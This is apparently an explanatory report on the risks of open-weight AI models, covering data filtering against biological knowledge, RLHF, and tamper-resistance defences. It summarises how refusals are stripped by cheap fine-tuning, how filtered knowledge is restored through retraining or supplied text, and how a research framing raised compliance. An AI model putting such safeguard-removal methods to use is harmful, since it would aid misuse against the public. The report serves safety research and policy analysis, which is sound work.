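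In Anthropic's published reply, Amodei opposed banning open-weight models as a category and welcomed those without dangerous capabilities. He wrote that open models may be riskier than closed ones, since developers can hardly guard them or monitor their use, and nobody can recall them. This risk is the same whether a model comes from China or elsewhere. But forbidding American businesses to use such models would not help, since cyberattacks and biological attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses.

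Amodei instead wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would need to take part. In his view, whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He points to modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as one promising way to make open models safer.

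Amodei also rejected the claims in the industry's open letter that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

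So Amodei accepts the open release of weaker models without testing, and appears willing to accept the release of capable ones if tests show the risk is low enough. Amodei (2026) similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse any AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. On this view, good training could make a model safe to publish.

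In the July statement, Amodei did not say how capable a model must be before testing becomes mandatory, or what should happen if a model fails. If testers assumed that attackers would fine-tune the model, a strict limit on what the fine-tuned version could do might block every open model near the frontier without an explicit ban, while a looser limit might block almost none.

### Closed models can be tricked or leaked

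The state-backed hackers whom OpenAI caught were using closed models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent misuse. People also find ways to trick closed models into answering requests they should refuse. If these tricks were easy and kept working for a long time, a closed model would be nearly as useful to an attacker as an open one. These problems narrow the gap between open and closed models, but some gap remains as long as companies can detect some attackers, close their accounts and block the tricks they used.

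Antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, argues that leaks of closed models are the real danger. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and the wrong goals could make it as widely available as an open release would. By contrast, developers test open models before publishing them, and by then similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time.

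The effect of leaks can be written as

M(closed) = (1 − L) × M(guarded) + L × M(leaked)

where L is the chance that the weights get out, M(guarded) is the expected misuse if they stay in, and M(leaked) is the expected misuse if they don't. If L is 10 percent, and a leaked model does as much harm as a published one, keeping the model closed still avoids 90 percent of the extra misuse that publication would cause.

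antirez is right that a leak could expose a stronger and less tested model than any that companies choose to publish. But publishing one model does nothing to stop an employee from leaking another. This is a good argument for better security at the laboratories and only a weak one for open release. The earlier API access that antirez mentions is more helpful, because developers can watch how people use a similar model before anyone publishes the weights. Even then, they mostly learn about the model with its safeguards in place.

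### The cost of running a large model

An attacker who downloads a very large model also needs hardware to run it. Kimi recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost $192 an hour, or about $32,000 a week. Most amateurs could not afford to run K3 privately at that price. It would not stop an organised criminal group that expected to earn more than that from a week of attacks, and it would hardly matter to a government.

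Altering the model can cost more than running it. Ordinary fine-tuning stores extra numbers for each weight while it computes the changes, and commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For K3 that is about 45 terabytes, compared with 2.8 terabytes to hold the model at one byte per weight. Cheaper methods need far less extra memory because they leave the original weights fixed and train a small add-on. Either way, only one group has to pay for the alteration, and everyone else who uses the altered model pays only to run it.

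People who cannot afford the hardware can use a hosting company, which may screen their requests. But some companies rent out machines without checking what customers run on them, and a hosting company in another country could deliberately offer an altered model. Screening by reputable hosts therefore helps prevent casual misuse, but a determined group can avoid it.

High costs also become less of a protection over time, because chips improve while the published weights remain available. Some capable models are also much smaller than K3, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which has about a ninth as many weights. In 2024 OpenAI suggested that developers need not assess a model for catastrophic risk if it cost much less to train than the leading ones, because such models seemed unlikely to be that dangerous on the evidence at the time. Distillation has since made this assumption less reliable. In his July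 statement, Amodei describes distillation as much more efficient than training from scratch, and as a way for Chinese developers to come within a few months of the American frontier.

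## Does filtering training data keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains only what the model can already do. If the developer kept text on a dangerous subject out of the training data, the altered model may be of little help with it. Data filtering is therefore the strongest reason to think that better datasets could make open release safer, provided that the model actually lacks the dangerous knowledge and attackers can't easily add it back.

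In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest public test of whether filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. The team came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. They trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. As a harmless proxy, they used published research on subjects such as virology that a weapon maker would need to understand. This let them publish their methods, but it also means they measured the loss of background knowledge rather than of the ability to make weapons.

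### How the filter chose what to remove

The pretraining data held about 410 million documents. Running a careful classifier on all of them would have taken a lot of compute, so the team built a two-stage filter.

The first stage checked documents against a list of technical terms. To build the list, the team took 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as proxy material. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to pick out terms that rarely appear in ordinary text and then to confirm that each was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were just as common in general biology papers, which left 6,178, including "filoviruses" and "inactivated vaccine". A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed and stayed in.

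In the second stage, a small language model, trained as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain proxy material. The conference version of the paper (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. The classifier removes a text on the steps needed to create a pathogen but keeps advice to cover your cough so as not to spread pathogens. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus is not sent to the classifier because it contains no listed term.

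The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of mid-training documents. The weak filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents. The team replaced those documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model would still see plenty of science.

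On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98 percent of the proxy documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. The team accepted this because they thought missing a dangerous document was worse than losing a harmless one. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, even with both stages applied throughout.

### How much the models still knew

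Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their data, so any difference in their knowledge must have come from the filter or from chance.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Many can be answered using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. The team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second test on 1,076 of the questions, showing the model one answer at a time. They counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

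| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological risk, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

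General ability barely changed, although the filters removed millions of harmless documents. The increase on LAMBADA is probably mostly noise, since the team reports 51.9 percent for the unfiltered model in another comparison.

The scores on biological risk are easier to interpret after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

share of knowledge left = (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25)

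With the options shown, the weakly filtered model scored 34.0 percent and the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the weak filter left 9 of 18 points, or half of the measured knowledge. With the options hidden, it left about 16 percent, and the strong filter left none that the test could detect. The test with hidden options is probably the better guide, because a model that can compare four options can rule some out without knowing the subject. To check whether the filtered model was simply worse at multiple-choice tests, the team trained it and the unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

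However, these models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the public test, and even that model had only modest knowledge of the subject.

Anthropic found a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. In the models they call medium-sized, accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where chance is again 25 percent. By the same formula, two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, mathematics, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, and recommended that others study this.

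Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can score well on example documents without reducing what a model knows about weapons. They compared five ways of detecting harmful text on artificial documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Yet when they used Claude to recheck what the small model had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data and testing what it knows, rather than by the filter's accuracy on examples.

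Few developers have published such tests. According to EleutherAI's shorter article about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, companies that reported filtering for safety did not describe their methods, how much data they removed or how filtering affected what the model could do. Results also vary, and nobody fully understands why. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the successes in biology with OpenAI's gpt-oss, where filtering was ineffective. They suspect that the results depend heavily on the details.

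### Why clean data does not teach restraint

Filtering appears to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model but not to prevent harmful behaviour. Two other research teams removed toxic or other harmful text from training data, then gave their models safety training. Both found that these models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of this work and found that filtering did not consistently make such models harder to alter either.

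They suggest that the difference depends on how much a model has to know. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues say that very specialised topics may be difficult to filter too.

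A developer may be able to keep much of a science out of a model by choosing its training data carefully, but that won't teach the model to decline requests. Better datasets therefore give only limited support to the case for open release.

### Teaching the knowledge back

A filtered model is safe to publish only if an attacker cannot add the missing dangerous knowledge through further training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the 24,453 expert-labelled papers, going through the set twice, over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models gained some of the knowledge but still had noticeably less of it than the unfiltered model at the end.

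For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, one of the most durable safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. It trains a small add-on that scrambles the model's internal activity when a text touches the forbidden subject. Before any attack, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. After a little further training on the papers, the model's scores returned to the unfiltered level. Earlier safeguards of this kind typically failed within a few hundred training steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

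Circuit breaking also failed when the team trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, but the same training did not change the filtered models' scores on biological risk. This is an advantage for an open model because companies routinely train such models on their own documents and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

The team also tried replacing the filtered information with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers to include errors, then added the results to mid-training. This seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but it often raised the model's scores on the subject it was supposed to obscure. The researchers suspect the false papers still made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

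Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier tests used, but an attacker can afford many more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. One attack took roughly 10 hours of processor time, or about $50 at $5 an hour. This may be somewhat too low, because the filtered models had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones by the end of that run. Even if full recovery took ten times as long, it would cost about $500, and whoever paid could share the result with everyone else.

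An attacker also needs the right text. O'Brien and colleagues thought getting it might be the main obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000. An attacker would need less, since some of that money paid for writing questions. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the expensive part was knowing which ones to choose. Dangerous instructions may be much harder to find than this proxy material. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering is "tamper-resistant", and hopes this is enough against people who can't get much data.

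Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. They trained models on text without medical material, but at intervals adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to reach the level of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. If the same ratio held for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, an attack costing $100 would cost about $2,000, which would deter a curious amateur but not an organised group. The result suggests that a safeguard lasts longer if developers build it in while the model is still learning. However, *DETER* did not use reinforcement learning, and it dealt with what models know, not their willingness to help with dangerous requests.

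### Whether filtering works in larger models

All of these experiments used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, in which case filtering would become less effective as models grew.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They suspected that filters miss short passages in otherwise harmless documents, as when GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English pages. So they hid individual medical tokens instead of dropping whole documents.

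The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with model size. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. After the same refusal training, it also declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, perhaps because unfamiliar material was easy for it to distinguish from familiar material.

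Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a language model learns from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering harmed the larger models' predictions about viruses more and left their predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models did.

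Filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least up to a few billion weights, but it remains cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's lost performance with between $47 and $79 of computing time. The cost rose with size and might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford's results are less encouraging, because larger models needed less further training to catch up, as a proportion of their pretraining computation. Neither study tested a model close to the size of a leading open one, so the cost of restoring knowledge to a filtered model with trillions of weights is still a guess.

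### Giving the model the missing text

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and put the missing information in the prompt. A filtered model that learned no facts about a certain virus in training can still read about it there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with 1,000 new questions based on summaries of papers from the removed material. The models scored little better than chance without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. This was an easy version of the task because each summary contained the answer and nothing misleading, whereas a model that has to search for its own sources will sometimes find the wrong ones.

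Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts how a model processes a subject, whatever the source of the information. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking failed to answer even with the summary in the prompt. But an attacker who has the weights can also combine methods. When the team first trained the models further on the papers and then supplied the summaries, all of the defences failed.

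This weakness can be useful in a closed model. A company could sell everyone a model that lacks the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only for customers it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. It can also scan prompts for the material that was filtered out. Neither control works once people run the model on their own machines.

In 2025 the team did not find text supplied to a model very alarming, pointing out that anyone who could find the right paper for a model could also read it without one. This is fair for a model that only answers questions, since repeating a page adds little for someone who already has it. The argument is less convincing for a model that can explain a difficult paper to a novice, combine it with fifty others and work out why an experiment failed.

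### Rebuilding what the filter removed

One objection to filtering is that a model that reasons well enough might work out a dangerous conclusion it never read. A filter can remove every document that states the conclusion but leave in the general chemistry or biology from which it follows. The objection is also that the model would use the same skills that make it valuable in medicine or engineering, so a developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at science.

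There is some evidence that models can fill gaps in this way. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred facts that their training data only implied, and they list it as an open question whether harmless data can produce dangerous abilities. Maiwald and colleagues found a limited case. They further trained their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predictions about viral proteins, and 33 percent of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the non-viral data replaced only part of what was missing.

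However, reasoning can't replace every kind of knowledge. Nobody can work out from a textbook how a particular virus behaved in a particular experiment without running the experiment or reading the results. Much practical laboratory skill is similar, because people learned it when a procedure went wrong. Filtering should be most effective at keeping this kind of knowledge out of a model, and WMDP-Bio tests much of it.

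The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to show whether a capable model could reconstruct the knowledge filtered out of its training data. They answered single questions, had no instruction training and could not work through a long problem. The best models of late 2026 reason far better, so the fact that a small model in 2025 could not rebuild missing biology is little evidence of what they could do. A proper test would train a model that reasons well on filtered data, then give it days to reconstruct the missing material.

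### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

None of these experiments removed material on hacking. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to keep it by including cybersecurity papers among the examples of text unrelated to biological risk. Casper and colleagues consider it unresolved whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attack is to defence in computer security. Moonshot has since tried filtering out such material with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

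Much of the dangerous material in biology is in specialised papers that most users never need, whereas security information is widespread. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, describes using a classifier to pull security-related text from the web. After mixing in some general educational text and removing duplicates, the developers had about 52 million documents, or 46.8 billion tokens.

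Much of this text helps both attackers and defenders. Beginners' courses explain the buffer overflow, the memory flaw described earlier, so that students will write safer code. Software companies describe buffer overflows in warnings to customers, and the fixes they publish show which lines of code were at fault. An attacker can learn from all of this material, but a model trained without it would be a worse programmer and a much worse defender.

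A determined developer could remove the most dangerous material, such as working attack code and tutorials on breaking into networks. The model might still rebuild much of it, because software is unusually easy to reason about. A program's flaws follow from its code, which the model can read, and the model can test an attack by running it. A model with a computer can try thousands of variations in an afternoon, while a biologist has to wait for an experiment. Reinforcement learning on code rewards this sort of persistence, and filtering the pretraining data doesn't remove a skill the model learns later through practice. Filtering is therefore likely to protect less against hacking than against biological weapons.

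### From chatbots to agents

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, had become more critical of his own work by autumn 2026. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, since attackers can still train a model on the relevant data or put it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had reported both problems, but O'Brien worried that it had been too optimistic. He thought it had focused on what filtering can do, when it should have stressed that filtering is inadequate against someone who has the weights.

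O'Brien also withdrew the reassurance about people who could read the papers for themselves, because a capable assistant that could act on information had turned out to be very different from access to the information alone. He had been thinking of the chatbots of summer 2025, which seemed to add little for someone who already had a search engine and the right documents. By autumn 2026, he was running a group of Claude agents day and night to automate his experiments, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program.

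Agents make both ways around a filter easier. An agent can search for papers, read hundreds of them and keep notes, so the user no longer has to find the right page and paste it into the prompt. An agent can also help alter the weights. In 2025, an attacker needed to know how to train a language model and which texts to train it on. An agent that can write and debug training code and sort through scientific papers could do much of this work for someone who knows neither. The agent could run on a different model, so the filtered model would not have to help. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this makes altering the weights easier, but it weakens the hope that a shortage of expertise and data would protect filtered models.

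O'Brien still thinks open-weight models could be very useful to outside safety researchers. He wants their developers to invest in methods that would stop a model from learning the dangerous material later, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do this well, and that spending more on existing techniques won't be enough.

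## Does safe behaviour learned by reinforcement survive changes to the weights?

Removing text about a subject from the training data can keep a model from learning that subject, but the model still has to learn when to decline a request. Developers mostly teach this after pretraining. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In an open model, the refusal behaviour has to last even when the person running the model wants to remove it.

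### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Developers first train a reward model on people's preferences between answers. It gives any answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

Here x is the request, A and B are the answers, r is the reward model's score, and e is about 2.718. If both answers score the same, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If a refusal scores 2.0 and instructions for making a poison score 0.5, it predicts that 82 percent of people would prefer the refusal. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

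The developers then train the language model to score well without moving too far from where it started. They look for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) ]

- x is a request from the training set, and y is the answer the model gives.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- p(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer y to request x.
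- p₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, which stays fixed.
- β is a positive number that sets how much it costs to move away from the starting model.
- E means the average over requests and over the answers the model gives to them.

For example, suppose the model is now ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.4 that answer loses about 0.9 points. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only a rough guide to what people like. It was trained on fairly ordinary answers, so it may give high scores to strange text that nobody would choose.

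### Why it changes willingness more than knowledge

If this training worked perfectly, the model would end up with the probabilities

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. An answer the starting model would never give still has a probability of zero, however much people would have liked it.

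Suppose someone asks for instructions to make a poison. The reward model gives refusals a score of 1 and any instructions a score of −1, and β is 0.4. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| Answer | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | 60% | 3.8% |
| Incorrect instructions | 30% | 1.9% |
| Refusal | 10% | 94.3% |

After the training, the model refuses almost every question about poisons. But when it does answer, it is still twice as likely to be right as wrong, just as before. The training has therefore left the knowledge in place, and someone who has the weights only needs to make the model refuse less often.

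Real training only approximates this formula, and the example assumes that people object equally to correct and incorrect instructions. The example also covers only safety training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is different because it can add a good deal of ability.

Restraint may also be fragile because pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training does. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a theory by Ji and colleagues (2024), called elasticity, that this imbalance makes a model tend to spring back towards what it learned in pretraining. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models consistently fitted the training data better when moving away from safe behaviour than when moving towards it.

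### How long refusals last

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples, for at most a few dollars, was enough to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals. That same year, Lermen and colleagues reduced the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1 percent for less than $200.

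Refusals have not become much harder to remove since then. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article, reports a trial in which the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Across the whole sample, 57 percent were full refusals. The two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Two models are a small sample, but the article also notes that people have removed the safety training from large open models within days of release, and that targeted removal has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

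Stripping a model of its safe behaviour sometimes makes it perform measurably worse. But an attacker may not need to alter the model. In the same trial, saying that a request was for research, instead of stating a harmful purpose, raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent.

### What OpenAI found when it trained its own model for harm

Developers of open models have usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to what someone could do with an altered copy. OpenAI's researchers therefore altered gpt-oss themselves before its release in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because the model's ability in that area was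 far below a worrying level.

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by retraining a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with OpenAI's reinforcement learning system.

Further training brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI had given the model its latest safety training, so this is good evidence that a well-funded attacker can remove the refusals that even a leading company trains into a model, without ruining the model.

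To judge how much harm the altered model could do, the team compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They chose o3 because OpenAI had rated it below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

In biology, the altered model improved greatly, partly because it had stopped refusing. On a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, but the altered one did better than human experts, who score about 20 percent. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and otherwise scored lower. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored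 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was generally the strongest open model, though on most tests another open model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss without browsing.

In hacking, extra training on 264 practice challenges made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. Someone searching for flaws in private could make that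 many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

#### Halving the biology data made little difference

The study also tested a mild form of data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut the text in several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, so o4-mini should have done better in biology if the cut had worked. But the two models performed about equally well after the researchers removed their refusals in the same way.

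This result need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering did reduce what models knew about biology, because the two studies tested different things. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove nearly all text on its chosen subject and compared models that differed only in their data. OpenAI halved some datasets and compared two separate products, which may have differed in other ways. A model can learn a fact from half as many documents, so halving the data may not be enough. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may also mean attackers could not gain much by giving gpt-oss more biology text, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that adding back the removed documents might have made the model more capable.

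#### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because the researchers concluded that doing so would add little marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall and only slightly better in biology than existing open models.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not retrained, so they probably underestimated the rivals and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their specialised datasets were small and their tools were simple. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it brought in SecureBio for some of the tests.

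OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, and released it because even an unrestrained version was not capable enough to add much danger. The study is sometimes useful to advocates of open release, since it shows a developer testing for the worst case and then publishing. But OpenAI's reasoning would count against releasing a much stronger model, however carefully its developer had taught it to refuse.

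Open models have since become much better at hacking. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day reach the "High" level. They also warned against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases, each barely better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

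In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, apart from OpenAI's, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo by retraining the model, so researchers have tried to make that retraining fail. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen such defences and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but is meant to make its general ability collapse at the same time, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

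Many of these defences simulate an attack during training. In simplified form, they look for weights θ that minimise

A(θ) + λ R(θ′)

A(θ) measures how badly the model handles ordinary requests and how often it fails to refuse harmful ones. θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, and R(θ′) is a penalty for what the defender wants to avoid in the attacked model. In an anchoring defence, the penalty applies if that model has become harmful, and in a self-destruction defence, it applies if the model is still useful. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

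The weakness of this approach is that it simulates an attack of limited length, which may last a single training step or a few dozen, while a real attacker can keep training. The attacker also sees the finished model before choosing how long to train it.

The team tested what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They applied six of the defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and attacked each defended model at three training intensities, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through 9,000 harmful examples three times. The team scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were.

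In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37. At the highest intensity, the defences made almost no difference to how harmful Meta's Llama 3.1 became. The six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

One defence, VAA, held up on one model. It kept the harmfulness of Zephyr, a small open chat model, below 0.07 throughout the attack. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr averaged only 42.5 percent on general ability tests, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended version, and few people would choose to use a model that had lost so much ability. In some other runs, the attack itself also made the model less capable. Alibaba's Qwen3, defended with VAA, ended with a harmfulness of 0.24, and its ability score fell from 45.5 to 25.5 percent during the attack.

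The study covered six defences out of fifteen, ran each attack once, and used only one set of harmful examples. Still, outside testers have repeatedly found these defences weaker than their inventors reported. In an earlier study, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the test setup could overturn the published results for two well-known defences. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues put the best result confirmed by outsiders at several hundred training steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though that estimate would be too low for a model as large as Kimi K3.

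Developers might instead wait until testing reveals a dangerous ability, then remove it from the finished model. The removal would have to withstand deliberate attack and leave the model's other skills intact. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested several methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including factual recall and running code, and none met all of these requirements. According to the paper, perfect protection is impossible because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Developers can only try to make the ability as hard as possible to recover.

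### Putting safe behaviour into pretraining

Some researchers suspect that safe behaviour is fragile because models learn it so late in training, and have tried adding examples of it during pretraining, when the model learns most of what it knows. This is the second sense of "early" in the case for good training, although the best-known experiments train on text rather than using reinforcement learning.

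In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). A language model then rewrote moderately unsafe passages to explain the subject and its dangers. For example, it turned a page about lynching postcards into a conversation between a parent and child about racism. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then into moral lessons written like educational web pages.

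After pretraining, every model received the same kind of instruction and safety training, and all of them then refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared only after the team trained the models further on school mathematics problems:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
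| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Leaving out unsafe text made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had never seen what it was supposed to refuse. Adding good examples helped much more.

The team reduced the rate further, to 8.4 percent, by also inserting a special warning tag into unsafe passages during pretraining. When they introduced the tag only during the later instruction training, about 30 percent of harmful requests still succeeded, which is good evidence that introducing it early matters. But the tag is designed to work with a method that steers the model away from risky wording as it writes, and a person running a private copy can leave that method out. The 20 percent figure is therefore probably the better guide for an open release.

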